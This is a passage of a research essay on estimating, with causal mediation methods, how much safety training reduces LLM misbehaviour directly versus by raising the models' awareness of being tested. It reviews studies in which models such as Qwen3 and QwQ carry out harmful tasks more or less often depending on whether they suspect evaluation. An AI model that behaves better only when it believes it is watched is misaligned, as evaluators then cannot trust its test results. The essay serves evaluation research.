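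The condition on the mediator is the weak point in most experiments. Imai and colleagues discuss a study in which 136 students watched one of two versions of a news report about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. The researchers wanted to know whether the report changed tolerance of the Klan by changing how much students cared about public order. They randomised the report but not this concern, and a student's political ideology could affect both the concern and the tolerance. The laboratory likewise does not randomise awareness, which may share causes with the outcome. Researchers cannot use data from such an experiment to check whether the condition holds.

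A mediator must also come before the outcome. If an agent falsifies a ledger and only then remarks that the scenario looks staged, the remark cannot have caused the falsification. A laboratory that labels whole transcripts would count the agent as aware, so it should record when the suspicion first appeared.

The last assumption in the table is called cross-world independence, because it connects what happens under one treatment with what would have happened under another. According to the textbook, no experiment could verify it, but part of it is easy to satisfy with language models. If the two models use separate random numbers, then on any one prompt the untrained model's awareness is independent of the trained model's run. But the assumption also covers awareness and behaviour within the same model, and that part fails whenever something in the run affects both.

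### When training changes a shared cause

Besides changing awareness, safety training may make a model more cautious, lengthen its reasoning, or add to its knowledge of its own situation, including what AI laboratories do and how they test models. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to notice both signs of a test and that an action is harmful. Caution and situational knowledge could also affect both awareness and behaviour. Each is a training-induced confounder, a shared cause of awareness and misbehaviour that training has altered.

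The following invented example has one such confounder, reasoning length. For simplicity, all prompts are alike. Training makes long reasoning more common and also makes the model more suspicious, whether its reasoning is long or short.

| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with short reasoning | 60% | 40% |
| Awareness in short runs | 10% | 55% |
| Awareness in long runs | 60% | 80% |
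| Awareness in all runs | 30% | 70% |
| Misbehaviour, short and unaware | 60% | 60% |
| Misbehaviour, short and aware | 20% | 20% |
| Misbehaviour, long, aware or not | 10% | 10% |
| Misbehaviour in all runs | 37.6% | 21.2% |

The total effect is −16.4 points. If the laboratory ignores reasoning length, the mediation formula gives a direct effect of −5.7 points and an indirect effect of −10.7. Some of the indirect effect is spurious, because the trained model's aware runs more often have long reasoning, which reduces misbehaviour by itself.

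Adjusting for length as if it were a property of the prompt creates a different error. Among runs of the same length and awareness, the two models misbehave equally often, so the direct effect appears to be zero. As with the cautious drafts earlier, the adjustment removes a real improvement, because training reduced misbehavior by making long reasoning more common. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* describes the same dilemma in a medical study, where ignoring this kind of confounder causes problems and so does conditioning on it in the ordinary way.

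Measuring reasoning length perfectly does not solve this, because the natural effects depend on which runs of the untrained model correspond to which runs of the trained model, and the table does not specify that. To calculate Y(1,A(0)), the laboratory has to know how aware the untrained model would have been in the runs where the trained model reasons briefly.

| The trained model's short runs correspond to | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect |
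|---|---|---|
| Short runs of the untrained model | −9.2 points | −7.2 points |
| A random selection of its runs | −12.4 points | −4.0 points |
| Long runs of the untrained model | −17.2 points | +0.8 points |

In the top row, the untrained model was aware in 10% of the corresponding runs. At that level of awareness, the trained model would misbehave in 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56% of its short runs and 10% of its long ones, or 28.4% overall, which is 9.2 points below the untrained model's 37.6%. In the bottom row, the untrained model was aware in 60% of the corresponding runs, and the same calculation gives 20.4%. All three rows are consistent with the same records, but they give different answers even on whether the rise in awareness reduced misbehaviour.

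Statisticians call an effect "identified" when the data and the stated assumptions determine its value. Imai and colleagues credit Avin, Shpitser and Pearl with proving in 2005 that natural effects are not identified in this situation without a further assumption. Robins proposed assuming that the direct effect of the treatment is the same at every level of the mediator. Imai and colleagues note that other statisticians have called this assumption very restrictive and unrealistic. It fails in the example, where training lowers misbehaviour by 10 points if both models are kept unaware, but by only 2 points if both are kept aware.

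The controlled direct effect is easier to recover. The textbook gives a method for two sequential treatments where the first affects a variable that comes between them. Here the treatments are training and awareness, and the variable between them is reasoning length. The laboratory takes each model's unaware misbehaviour rate at each length and weights it by how common that length is in all of that model's runs, not only the unaware ones. This gives 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30% for the trained model and 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40% for the untrained model. The difference is the correct effect of −10 percentage points, while comparing only unaware runs gives −8.6.

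This works only if awareness is as good as random among runs of one model with the same prompt and reasoning length. The laboratory would also have to measure caution and situational knowledge, which are both harder to measure than reasoning length. Awareness could also lengthen the reasoning that follows it, so the laboratory should count only the reasoning before the model became suspicious.

### Interventional effects

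Tyler VanderWeele, Stijn Vansteelandt and Robins defined interventional effects in 2014 to deal with confounders that the treatment changes. These effects avoid the question of which runs correspond. They describe what would happen if someone set awareness by lottery in every run, with odds that match one model's awareness rate on that prompt. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* gives the formula for the average outcome under such a lottery. In the laboratory's notation, for model t with awareness drawn at the rate of model t′, it is:

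**Σ over x, l and a of E[Y | T=t, L=l, A=a, X=x] × P(L=l | T=t, X=x) × P(A=a | T=t′, X=x) × P(x)**

L is the confounder, which here is reasoning length. Its distribution comes from the model whose behaviour the laboratory is studying, and only the awareness rate comes from the other model.

| Model | Awareness set by lottery at | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30% | 32.8% |
| Trained | 30% | 25.2% |
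| Trained | 70% | 18.8% |

The interventional direct effect is 25.2 − 32.8 = −7.6 points, and the interventional indirect effect is 18.8 − 25.2 = −6.4 points. The direct effect includes the benefit of longer reasoning because only the route through awareness is held constant.

The two effects add up to −14 points, not to the total effect of −16.4, because they assume that awareness is assigned by lottery. In real runs, awareness is more common when the reasoning is long, where it makes no difference to behaviour. A lottery spreads awareness evenly, which moves some of it to short runs, where it reduces misbehaviour. Misbehaviour therefore falls in both models even if their awareness rates stay the same. A laboratory that reported these effects as shares of the measured improvement would be describing runs with lottery-assigned awareness, which never took place.

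Estimating a natural effect by taking awareness from a separate, randomly chosen run of the untrained model can produce nonzero effects even when training did nothing. If the "trained" model were an exact copy of the untrained one, taking awareness from a separate run would break its link with reasoning length and lower misbehaviour from 37.6% to 32.8%. The laboratory would then report a direct effect of −4.8 points and an indirect effect of +4.8 points. Interventional effects avoid this by drawing awareness at random on both sides of the comparison, which gives zero for both effects.

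*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) treats the natural direct effect as a special case of a broader family, in which the researcher chooses the distribution of the mediator. It also points out that a direct effect can be undefined when it is unclear whether the effect should begin before or after an intermediate variable. In the laboratory's case, the direct effect should include longer reasoning if the laboratory counts it as part of what training achieved, but not if the laboratory regards it as one more way of detecting tests.

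### Splitting training into two components

The separable effects approach, which Robins and Thomas Richardson proposed and Mats Stensrud and others developed, changes the treatment instead of manipulating awareness. The laboratory imagines that its training has two components. One acts on behaviour, for example by rewarding the model for reporting discrepancies. The other acts on awareness, for example through staged examples that teach the model what tests look like. In principle, the laboratory could train one model with both components, one with neither, and one with each component alone. The first two are the existing trained and untrained models.

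In Piccininni and Stensrud's surgery trial, where the anaesthetic occasionally kills, doctors want to know how the operation would affect survivors' quality of life if the anaesthetic were harmless. To answer this, they do not need to imagine forcibly preventing death or know who would have survived under both treatments. They could check the answer in a future trial with a new anaesthetic.

The corresponding quantity for safety training is a conditional separable effect, the effect of the behaviour component in episodes where the model is unaware of being tested, with the awareness component held fixed. The behaviour component must not affect awareness, so that adding it leaves the same episodes unaware.

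Piccininni and Stensrud prove that, under certain conditions, the conditional separable effect equals the unaware-only comparison, even if nobody has measured the shared causes of awareness and behaviour. Translated to safety training, the conditions are:

- training makes the model aware only by creating a new trigger for suspicion, which is enough by itself to make the model aware;
- whether the trigger fires has nothing to do with any other cause of awareness or misbehaviour;
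- the awareness component affects behaviour only through awareness;
- the behaviour component does not affect awareness;
- each model is unaware in at least some episodes.

The trigger then removes the same fraction of unaware episodes for every prompt, as in the earlier case where training spread suspicion evenly. The difference between the two models therefore comes only from the behaviour component.

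Two of Piccininni and Stensrud's examples show how easily the conditions fail. One is a trial in which pregnant smokers received either nicotine patches or e-cigarettes. After four weeks, 22.5% of the patch group and 39.9% of the e-cigarette group were still using their assigned product. If patches reduced use only by irritating the skin, and sensitive skin was unrelated to anything else that mattered, comparing the women who kept using their product would show the effect of a patch that did not irritate the skin. But the trial's researchers did not interpret that comparison causally. Piccininni and Stensrud suggest the researchers may have believed that a woman's early success in cutting down also affected whether she continued. A model's suspicion that it is being tested could similarly depend on how its task has gone so far.

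The other example is a vaccine with a rare fatal side effect. Assuming that the protective component does not affect survival is reasonable in a 15-day trial but not in a longer one, because protection from the disease also prevents deaths. This is the more serious problem for safety training. If Anthropic is right that teaching Claude Opus 4.5 to think about users' motives also made it more alert to tests, no version of that training could include one change without the other.

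OpenAI's measurements of o3 are also evidence against a trigger that fires evenly. The share of runs without metagaming, a rough proxy for unaware runs, more than doubled on Log Falsification but fell by about 40% on Sandbagging QA. An even trigger would have reduced both shares by the same factor. Independence is more plausible within a narrow group of similar prompts than across a whole set of tests.

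Piccininni and Stensrud also give a version for cases where the awareness component affects a measured variable, which in turn affects awareness and behaviour. The laboratory compares unaware episodes within each level of that variable and then averages the differences. In the example with reasoning length, all of these differences are zero, which would be correct if longer reasoning came from the awareness component. If it came from the behaviour component, the method would not apply, because that component would then affect awareness.

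### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Since the data cannot confirm that awareness is as good as random, Imai and colleagues recommend calculating how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Their method uses two linear equations, one predicting the mediator from the treatment and the other predicting the outcome from both. Each equation leaves an unexplained remainder. If nothing hidden affects both the mediator and the outcome, the two remainders are uncorrelated. The researcher recalculates the indirect effect for different assumed values of this correlation, called ρ.

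In the Klan experiment, the public-order report lowered tolerance by an estimated 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, and 0.51 points of this passed through attitudes to public order. The indirect effect would be zero only if ρ were −0.68. A hidden cause could produce that value if it explained 68% of the remaining variation in both attitudes and tolerance and moved them in opposite directions. Imai and colleagues expect ideology to move them in the same direction, since conservative students may both care more about order and be more tolerant of the Klan. Adjusting for ideology would then make the indirect effect larger.

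The direct effect, the remaining 0.03 points, is much more fragile. By the same formula, it reaches zero at a ρ of only about +0.05, in the direction that ideology would push it. A laboratory that wants to defend a direct effect should therefore run the calculation for that effect, because it can be fragile even when the indirect effect is robust.

When the outcome is a rate of misbehaviour, the laboratory can adapt the simpler formula that Richardson and colleagues give for an unrecorded factor. If an unrecorded feature raises misbehaviour by 50 points, it could explain away a natural direct effect of −11 points only if it were, on average, 22 points less common in the trained model's runs than in the untrained model's runs with the same awareness. This average weights aware and unaware runs by their shares of the untrained model's runs.

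Imai and colleagues' method covers only hidden causes that precede the treatment, such as a feature of the prompt, and not those that training changes, such as caution or reasoning length. VanderWeele and Chiba (2014) provide a technique that allows for them in *Sensitivity analysis for direct and indirect effects*. The laboratory could also repeat the calculation above under different assumptions about which runs correspond and report the whole range, which in the example is −9.2 to −17.2 points for the natural direct effect.

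### Copying an internal state from one model to another

Researchers cannot observe Y(1,A(0)) in people, but they can save and reuse a language model's internal state because it is a set of numbers. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another and let the second run continue.

Jesse Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis in 2020 to study gender bias in GPT-2. They changed a word in the prompt, such as an occupation, and measured how the probabilities of "he" and "she" changed. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept the original prompt but set that neuron to the value it had under the changed prompt. The resulting change in the probabilities is a natural indirect effect in Pearl's sense, with the prompt's wording as the treatment and the neuron as the mediator.

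Safety training is a treatment that changes the model itself, so activations have to be copied from one model to another. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues did this in 2024 with a Llama model and versions of it that others had fine-tuned, using a task that required tracking which object was in which box. They found that the original and fine-tuned models used largely the same internal circuit, and that copying activations from a fine-tuned model into parts of the original improved the original's performance.

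A laboratory could apply the method to awareness in four steps:

1. Run the untrained model on a prompt and save the activations that represent awareness.
2. Run the trained model on the same prompt.
3. Replace its corresponding activations with the saved ones.
4. Let the trained model finish, and record whether it misbehaves.

The misbehaviour rate over many prompts would estimate E[Y(1,A(0))] without the mediation formula or the assumption that awareness is random. If the laboratory copies the state at the end of the prompt, before either model has written anything, it also does not need to decide which runs correspond. No random choice has occurred yet, so each model has exactly one internal state for each prompt. However, the experiment then misses any suspicion that arises later, during the reasoning or after a strange tool output.

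Pearl anticipated this kind of operation when he argued that controlling the signals that enter a mechanism is more fundamental to causation than fixing a variable at a chosen value. A natural direct effect involves changing signals, because the part of the system that produces behaviour receives the new treatment but the mediator's value under the old treatment.

The procedure requires finding the activations that represent awareness, but awareness may not be a single state in one place. Detectors of awareness often give conflicting results, and models suspect different kinds of test. If the experiment copies only some of the relevant activations, it will underestimate the indirect effect. Suppose a trained model recognises every prompt in a set as a test and misbehaves on 5% of them, but would misbehave on 30% if unaware, and the untrained model recognises none of them. If copying removes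 the awareness in only half of the runs, misbehaviour rises to 17.5%, and the indirect effect appears to be −12.5 points instead of −25. The trained model also still has access to the prompt, so later layers could detect the test again.

Copying more activations creates the opposite problem. If the researcher replaces all the activations in one layer, the trained model receives everything the untrained model has computed by that point, including any representation of the request as harmful. The result would then combine the effects of awareness and caution, which is also why the ordinary runs were hard to interpret.

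The two checkpoints may also represent awareness differently. In the smaller OLMo 3 model, the direction associated with awareness had a similarity of 0.72 between the base model and later stages. Copying a shift of 10 units along the base model's direction would therefore move the later model 7.2 units along its own awareness direction and 6.9 units in an unrelated direction. Between stages after supervised fine-tuning, the similarity was at least 0.998, so the unrelated shift would be at most about 0.6 units. This makes patching more credible between two checkpoints separated by a short period of safety training than between a base model and a finished assistant. Even if the directions match, the rest of the network may have learned to respond to them differently, but that would be part of the effect of training.

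Imai and colleagues state a further assumption for mediation in general, that the outcome depends on the mediator's value and not on how that value came about. A patched model contains a combination of activations that neither model would produce by itself, so it may misbehave or refuse because its internal state is disordered, not because it has stopped suspecting a test. A laboratory can check for this by copying an unrelated state of similar size between the same two models. If behaviour changes just as much, the experiment has not isolated the effect of awareness.

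## Experiments that set awareness directly

Activation patching is meant to give the trained model the awareness that the untrained model had on each prompt. A controlled direct effect, where awareness is fixed, is simpler to estimate because the laboratory only has to put both models in the same state of awareness on every prompt. It can try to do this through the prompt or through the models' reasoning or activations.

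### Two models under two imposed conditions

The laboratory runs both models on the same prompts under two conditions, one meant to make a model believe the situation is real and the other meant to make it recognise a test. If both conditions worked perfectly in the earlier example with four fixed rates, the untrained model would misbehave in 40% of unaware episodes and the trained model in 30%. In aware episodes, the rates would be 20% and 5%. The controlled direct effect of training would therefore be −10 percentage points when the models are unaware and −15 when they are aware.

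Every prompt appears equally often in all four cells, so composition bias cannot arise. The laboratory also doesn't need to label episodes as aware or unaware to calculate the effects.

An experiment that sets awareness directly still needs some measure of awareness to check that the conditions worked. Suppose the untrained model misbehaves in 40% of episodes when unaware and 20% when aware, and the trained model in 30% and 5%. The true effect of training when the models are unaware is then a 10-point reduction. Suppose also that training made the model harder to convince, so the "unaware" condition fails in 10% of the untrained model's episodes and 40% of the trained model's. If these failures are unrelated to how tempting a prompt is, the untrained model misbehaves in 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38% of episodes in that condition and the trained model in 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20%, so training appears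 to reduce misbehaviour by 18 points.

Dropping the episodes where the condition failed would bring back post-treatment bias, because the failures depend on how each model responded. The laboratory should keep every episode and report how often the condition failed in each model.

The condition may also affect behaviour other than through awareness. A side effect of the same size in both models cancels out when the laboratory subtracts one rate from the other. But if the "unaware" condition directly raises misbehaviour from 40% to 42% in the untrained model and from 30% to 38% in the trained one, the estimated effect of training shrinks from −10 points to −4.

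### Stating the context in the prompt

The simplest way to set awareness is to tell the model whether it is being tested. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, did this with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. They compared the base model with the post-trained version, which had gone through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

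They used 20 tasks, ranging from requests for malware to a plot summary of *Pride and Prejudice*, and wrote each in two wordings. Every prompt opened with one of three statements, which described the request as part of an internal safety evaluation, as sent by a user in a live interaction, or as a standalone request. Each model answered every version seven times, which gave 280 answers per statement. A judge model that was not shown the statement classified the answers. The table shows how often each model gave harmful help.

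| Statement in the prompt | Base model | After post-training | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety evaluation | 26.1% | 3.6% | −22.5 points |
| Live interaction with a user | 20.4% | 7.1% | −13.3 points |
| Standalone request | 19.6% | 6.4% | −13.2 points |

If the statements had set awareness perfectly, the controlled direct effect of training would be −22.5 points for an aware model and −13.3 points for an unaware one. Testing under the evaluation statement would then overstate the effect on an unaware model by about 9 points. The gap arises because the evaluation statement, compared with the live-interaction statement, made the base model give harmful help more often and the post-trained model less often.

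The size of this gap is uncertain. One task supplied 29 of the post-trained model's 48 harmful answers. In the main analysis, post-training significantly changed the effect of the evaluation statement relative to the neutral one (p = 0.025). When Burnat and Davidson resampled whole tasks to allow for the small number of tasks, p rose to 0.18. They attribute the rise to unstable estimates for rare events, since 99.5% of the resamples gave an effect in the same direction.

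A second judge also classified the answers. It flagged any dangerous content, whereas the main judge looked for help with the harmful request. With the second judge's labels, the two OLMo models no longer differed significantly in how they reacted to the evaluation statement. The base model's answers were also much longer, averaging 433 tokens compared with 31 for the post-trained model, so the judges were assessing very different text. Post-training also covers much more than safety training, so differences between the two models can't be attributed to safety training alone.

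The pattern in OLMo may not hold for models from other developers. In Mistral-Small-3.2, Phi-3.5-mini and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the main judge found 9.3 to 17.5 points more harmful help when the models were told they were being evaluated than when they were told the interaction was live. Burnat and Davidson had only the post-trained versions of these models, so the figures do not show how training changed the models' reaction to these statements.

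### Disbelief and side effects

Burnat and Davidson measured behaviour but not awareness, so their models may not have believed the statements. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* found that models often still suspected a test when told they were deployed. In its experiments, accompanying text in the style of AI researchers raised the models' stated probability of being under evaluation by 13 to 27 percentage points, whichever statement the system prompt contained. Telling a model it is deployed may therefore fail to convince it when the prompt sounds as if a researcher wrote it.

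The wording of the statement matters too. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign to its answers when under test. A statement that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect than one that the scenario was not an evaluation. They point out that a deployed model can also be under evaluation, so the model could believe the deployment statement and still suspect a test. The live-interaction statement in the OLMo experiment may have been similarly weak.

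A statement can also influence behaviour without changing awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* tested 35 models on harmful requests described as hypothetical, real or graded. Where calling a request real or graded had a significant effect, it usually lowered compliance, by about 5 to 6 points, even though the first description should reduce suspicion of a test and the second should increase it. Calling a request hypothetical raised compliance by as much as 30 points in some models. A keyword rule detected only 1 significant effect among 140 combinations of model and description, while a judge model detected 21.

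*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports 12,800 judgments from 20 models about whether to start a war, made with and without one sentence presenting the task as an evaluation. The sentence changed the models' average answers and how much the features of a scenario influenced those answers. The effect of such a sentence may therefore depend on the mix of scenarios in the test, and a laboratory should not assume that it would be the same in deployment.

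### Why the statement is a poor instrument

*Value Leakage* reports that a note announcing an evaluation made almost all the tested models mention testing more often and give less biased answers. Dividing the note's effect on bias by its effect on awareness would estimate the effect of awareness if the note were what statisticians call an instrument, meaning a variable that is as good as random, changes the suspected cause, and affects the outcome only through that cause. Even then, the estimate might apply only to the cases where the note changed awareness.

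Suppose an announcement raises awareness from 20% to 60% of episodes and reduces misbehaviour by 12 points, but 8 of those points come from the word "safety", which makes the model more careful whether or not it believes the announcement. Awareness is responsible for the other 4 points, so its true effect is 4 / 0.4 = 10 points. Dividing all 12 points by 0.4 gives 30, which is 20 points too high because the division also scales up the 8 points that awareness didn't cause.

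Randomly choosing which prompts carry the announcement does not prevent this, because the announcement can affect answers in ways other than through awareness. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that their phrase "internal safety evaluation" combines the idea of a test with a reminder of safety. Their data do support a narrower claim about how post-training affects answers to prompts that contain a particular announcement. To claim more, a laboratory would have to show that the announcement affects answers only through awareness, or at least that its other effects are equal in the two models.

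### Bounds from suggestions in both directions

Economists have a similar problem when participants guess what an experimenter wants and try to provide it. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately created this pressure in both directions. In a game where people share money, for example, they told some participants that they were expected to give more than they normally would, and others that they were expected to give less. If these suggestions are stronger than any pressure already present in the experiment, the amount people would give without pressure lies between the two results.

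De Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks. Telling participants what the researchers expected changed their behaviour by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. Telling them that they would be doing the researchers a favour produced much wider bounds, averaging 0.6 standard deviations. In a task where pay increased effort, the bounds on the effect of pay excluded zero even with this stronger appeal, so participants' wish to please could not explain the whole effect.

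A laboratory could try to copy this by telling each model that it is under test in some episodes and that it isn't in others. The economists pushed giving both above and below its natural level, but a statement that the situation is real can only reduce suspicion, at best to zero. The unaware misbehaviour rate is then at one end of the range between the rates measured under the two statements, and it may be outside that range if the model partly disbelieves that the situation is real.

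Two statements meant as opposites may push behaviour in the same direction. In Burnat and Davidson's experiment, the post-trained OLMo model refused 59.3% of requests under the evaluation statement, 55.0% under the live-interaction statement and 47.5% under the neutral one. The difference between the live-interaction and neutral statements could be due to chance (p = 0.088). If it is real, both opposing statements raised the refusal rate, so the neutral rate does not lie between the rates they produced.

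An experiment could tell each model what the tester expects. Suppose the untrained model misbehaves in 42% of episodes when told that testers expect more misbehaviour than usual, and in 36% when told that they expect less. For the trained model, the rates are 31% and 26%. If each range contains the rate at which the model would misbehave if testers' expectations did not influence it, the effect of training lies between 26 − 42 = −16 points and 31 − 36 = −5 points. Stronger suggestions might widen the ranges to 25% to 50% for the untrained model and 8% to 40% for the trained model, which would put the effect between −42 and +15 points.

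These bounds assume that the models follow the suggestions rather than defy them. De Quidt and colleagues found strong support for this assumption in people. The bounds also assume that the suggestions are stronger than whatever the model already infers about the tester's wishes. An overt suggestion might make the trained model suspect a test of its boundaries and misbehave less under either suggestion, and the range could then miss the correct rate.

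De Quidt and colleagues also gave the same suggestion to both groups in the experiment on pay and effort, so that the groups would have similar beliefs about what the researchers wanted. The resulting estimates were all within 10% of the ordinary one. In the invented example, giving both models the same suggestion yields an estimated training effect of −11 or −10 points, depending on the suggestion. These estimates are much more precise than the bounds, but the method requires the suggestion to affect both models equally.

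### Editing the model's reasoning

Researchers can also leave the prompt unchanged and change what the model appears to have thought. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) did this with eight openly released reasoning models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, using four sets of 500 items covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions.

The researchers inserted a sentence about being evaluated into reasoning that contained no such remark, either at the start or about a third of the way through, and the model continued from there. Any inserted sentence might disturb the reasoning, so in control runs they inserted a reflective sentence unrelated to evaluation.

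They also removed remarks about a test that had arisen naturally. They cut the reasoning off just before the first such remark and had the model write the rest again, up to 20 times, until it finished without mentioning a test. In the control runs, they kept the first remark and had the model continue from there.

The effects were mostly very small. Knecht and colleagues measured them with Cohen's ω, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution. By convention, 0.1 counts as a small effect and 0.3 as a medium one. The effect on any of the four sets was at most 0.06 for inserting a remark a third of the way through and at most 0.12 for removing one.

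Remarks at the start of the reasoning had more influence. On political questions, they raised the share of noncommittal answers by 11.3 percentage points, an effect of 0.27. The same remarks placed a third of the way through had an effect of only 0.01. Knecht and colleagues suggest that models settle on an answer early and remark on a test afterwards. If so, the remark is a by-product of reasoning that has already settled the answer. But the result is also compatible with awareness affecting the answer from the moment the model reads the prompt, because a model that suspected a test would already have acted on that suspicion by a third of the way through.

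The removal arm has a weakness similar to that of the laboratory's original proposal. Knecht and colleagues kept only continuations without a remark about testing, and the models often kept writing new remarks until they reached the limit of 20 attempts. Suppose half of all continuations are cautious and half are bold. Cautious ones lead to misbehaviour 10% of the time and mention a test 90% of the time, while bold ones lead to misbehaviour 50% of the time and mention a test 30% of the time. Keeping only continuations that don't mention a test leaves seven bold ones for every cautious one, so misbehaviour rises from 30% to 45% even if the remark itself has no effect.

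The small effects in the removal arm make a large error of this kind unlikely, unless a real effect cancelled it. They are weaker evidence about latent awareness, which may remain after the remark is removed. The insertion arm avoids this selection because it keeps every continuation, whatever the model writes.

The effects may also have been small because the models rarely behaved unsafely to begin with. If a model misbehaves in 2% of episodes, awareness can lower the rate by at most 2 percentage points. Averaging over models hid some larger effects too. With remarks inserted a third of the way through, GPT-OSS-120b gave left-leaning political answers 26.1 percentage points more often, while other models that changed became more noncommittal. Most of the effect on safety came from Qwen3-32B.

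Aranguri and Bloom, by contrast, reported that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. Knecht and colleagues also tested that model, but not on the Fortress prompts that Aranguri and Bloom used, so the difference may come from the prompts.

### Steering the model's activations

Researchers can also try to change the internal state behind the remarks. In steering, they strengthen or weaken a pattern in the network that they associate with awareness and observe what the model does. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) identified such a pattern from sentences in which models mentioned a test, then modified the weights most closely aligned with it.

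The table shows how often three models carried out harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from a real university. Abdelnabi and Salem counted a task as carried out if the model called the tool the task required, so the results do not depend on a judge.

| Model | Steered towards unawareness | Unmodified | Steered towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
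| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

Making QwQ and the DeepSeek model more aware made them more likely to do harm, perhaps because they concluded that the task had no real consequences. Making Qwen3 less aware doubled its rate of harmful behavior, as one would expect if suspicion of a test had been restraining it. But making Qwen3 more aware also raised the rate slightly. The pattern across the three models was similar, with higher rates, when the tasks named an invented university.

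The experiment also shows that comparing natural episodes can be misleading. On a larger set of harmful requests, the unmodified QwQ carried out 16.4% of those where it seemed aware of a test and 38.8% of those where it did not. Abdelnabi and Salem attribute the gap to differences in how harmful the requests were. On requests from this set, steering QwQ against awareness lowered the share of answers that showed awareness from 17.7% to 0.8%, and steering toward it raised the share to 57.9%. Neither significantly changed how often QwQ carried out the request, though Abdelnabi and Salem caution that their judge may have missed partial compliance.

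They compared steered models with unmodified ones. A random change of the same size might also have affected behaviour by disturbing the network. If steering against awareness raised misbehaviour from 15% to 27%, and a random change raised it to 19%, at most 8 of the 12 percentage points would be specific to the chosen pattern.

The pattern may represent more than awareness, and even a random control cannot rule this out. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* by suppressing the neurons most strongly associated with remarks about testing. Suppression reduced the share of runs with these remarks from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Suppressing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect on the remarks.

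Refusals also fell in QwQ-32B, even in runs without a remark. The loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the decrease. The suppressed neurons also contributed to activity associated with refusal. When Feng and colleagues preserved that contribution while still suppressing the remarks, about half of the lost refusals returned.

A laboratory that attributed the whole decrease to awareness might therefore overstate the effect of awareness by a factor of two. Alternatively, these neurons may be part of how recognising a test normally leads to refusal. In that case, preserving their contribution to refusal would remove some of the effect the laboratory wants to measure. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

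It is also hard to confirm that steering changes latent awareness. Feng and colleagues used a probe to measure awareness in QwQ before it had written any reasoning. Suppressing the chosen neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, but suppressing random ones lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the apparent fall in awareness could therefore come from suppressing so many neurons, regardless of which ones.

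### Steering in models built to react to tests and in Claude

Steering has a clearer effect in models that researchers trained to behave differently under test. According to Feng and colleagues, Hua and colleagues (2025) steered such a model to act as if deployed even when the prompt contained a sign of a test. In Donnelly and colleagues' model, steering changed the use of the section sign less than a statement in the prompt did. Researchers trained a strong link between recognising a test and one particular behaviour into both models, so the models are useful for checking a method but do not show how strong the link is in an ordinary model.

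In the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier, misbehaviour rose when researchers suppressed features for fake or suspicious content, which suggests that some of the model's good behaviour on the tests depended on those features. But suppressing them might also have made the model less able to notice harmful requests, so reduced awareness of being tested may not explain the whole increase.

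*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* criticises steering that suppresses awareness as if awareness were a single quantity. The overall rate of remarks about being tested can fall while suspicion of a safety test changes by a different amount or not at all. A laboratory that checks only the overall rate might conclude that it had created an unaware condition even though the most relevant suspicion remained.

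### Why the findings differ

The results partly agree once a model's remarks about being tested are distinguished from its recognition of the test. Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing these remarks barely changed most models' answers, and Feng and colleagues found that losing them explained little of the fall in QwQ's refusals. Both findings suggest that what a model writes about a test usually matters less than the state that led it to write the remark. Kimi K2.5 appears to be an exception, at least on Fortress.

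The steering results are harder to reconcile, even for the same model. Abdelnabi and Salem made QwQ carry out fewer harmful tasks by steering it towards unawareness, while Feng and colleagues made it refuse less by suppressing the neurons associated with mentions of tests. The experiments used different tasks and measures of compliance, and probably changed different things. Abdelnabi and Salem's method also affected whether QwQ treated the scenario as real, since steering towards awareness raised the share of answers that treated it as hypothetical from 32.0% to 71.2%.

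A model may comply more if it thinks nothing is at stake and refuse more if it thinks someone is checking its boundaries. An intervention that changes both beliefs could therefore increase or decrease compliance, depending on which belief matters more for the task. The conflicting results are weak evidence that awareness has no consistent effect, because the experiments may have changed different kinds of awareness under the same name.

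Of the three approaches, a statement in the prompt is the easiest to interpret, because the laboratory knows exactly what it changed. Steering acts more directly on the awareness the laboratory wants to control, but its side effects are harder to identify. Inserted remarks help test whether the text itself influences behaviour. If all three gave similar estimates of the effect of training on unaware models, the result would be more convincing, because the approaches are unlikely to share side effects.

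### Interventions before and after training

Most of these experiments measure how awareness affects a single finished model, so they compare two cells in the same row of the four-cell design and cannot show how training changed behaviour at a fixed level of awareness. Only Burnat and Davidson measured harmful behaviour in matched models before and after training under different imposed conditions, and they studied the effect of post-training as a whole.

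Heidari and colleagues steered OLMo 3 at four stages of training, but they measured how strongly the model's output expressed awareness, not whether the model misbehaved. Feng and colleagues suppressed awareness-related neurons in three OLMo checkpoints and compared how often the models mentioned tests. Their detailed analysis of refusals was on QwQ. Neither experiment estimates the effect of safety training on misbehaviour with awareness held fixed.

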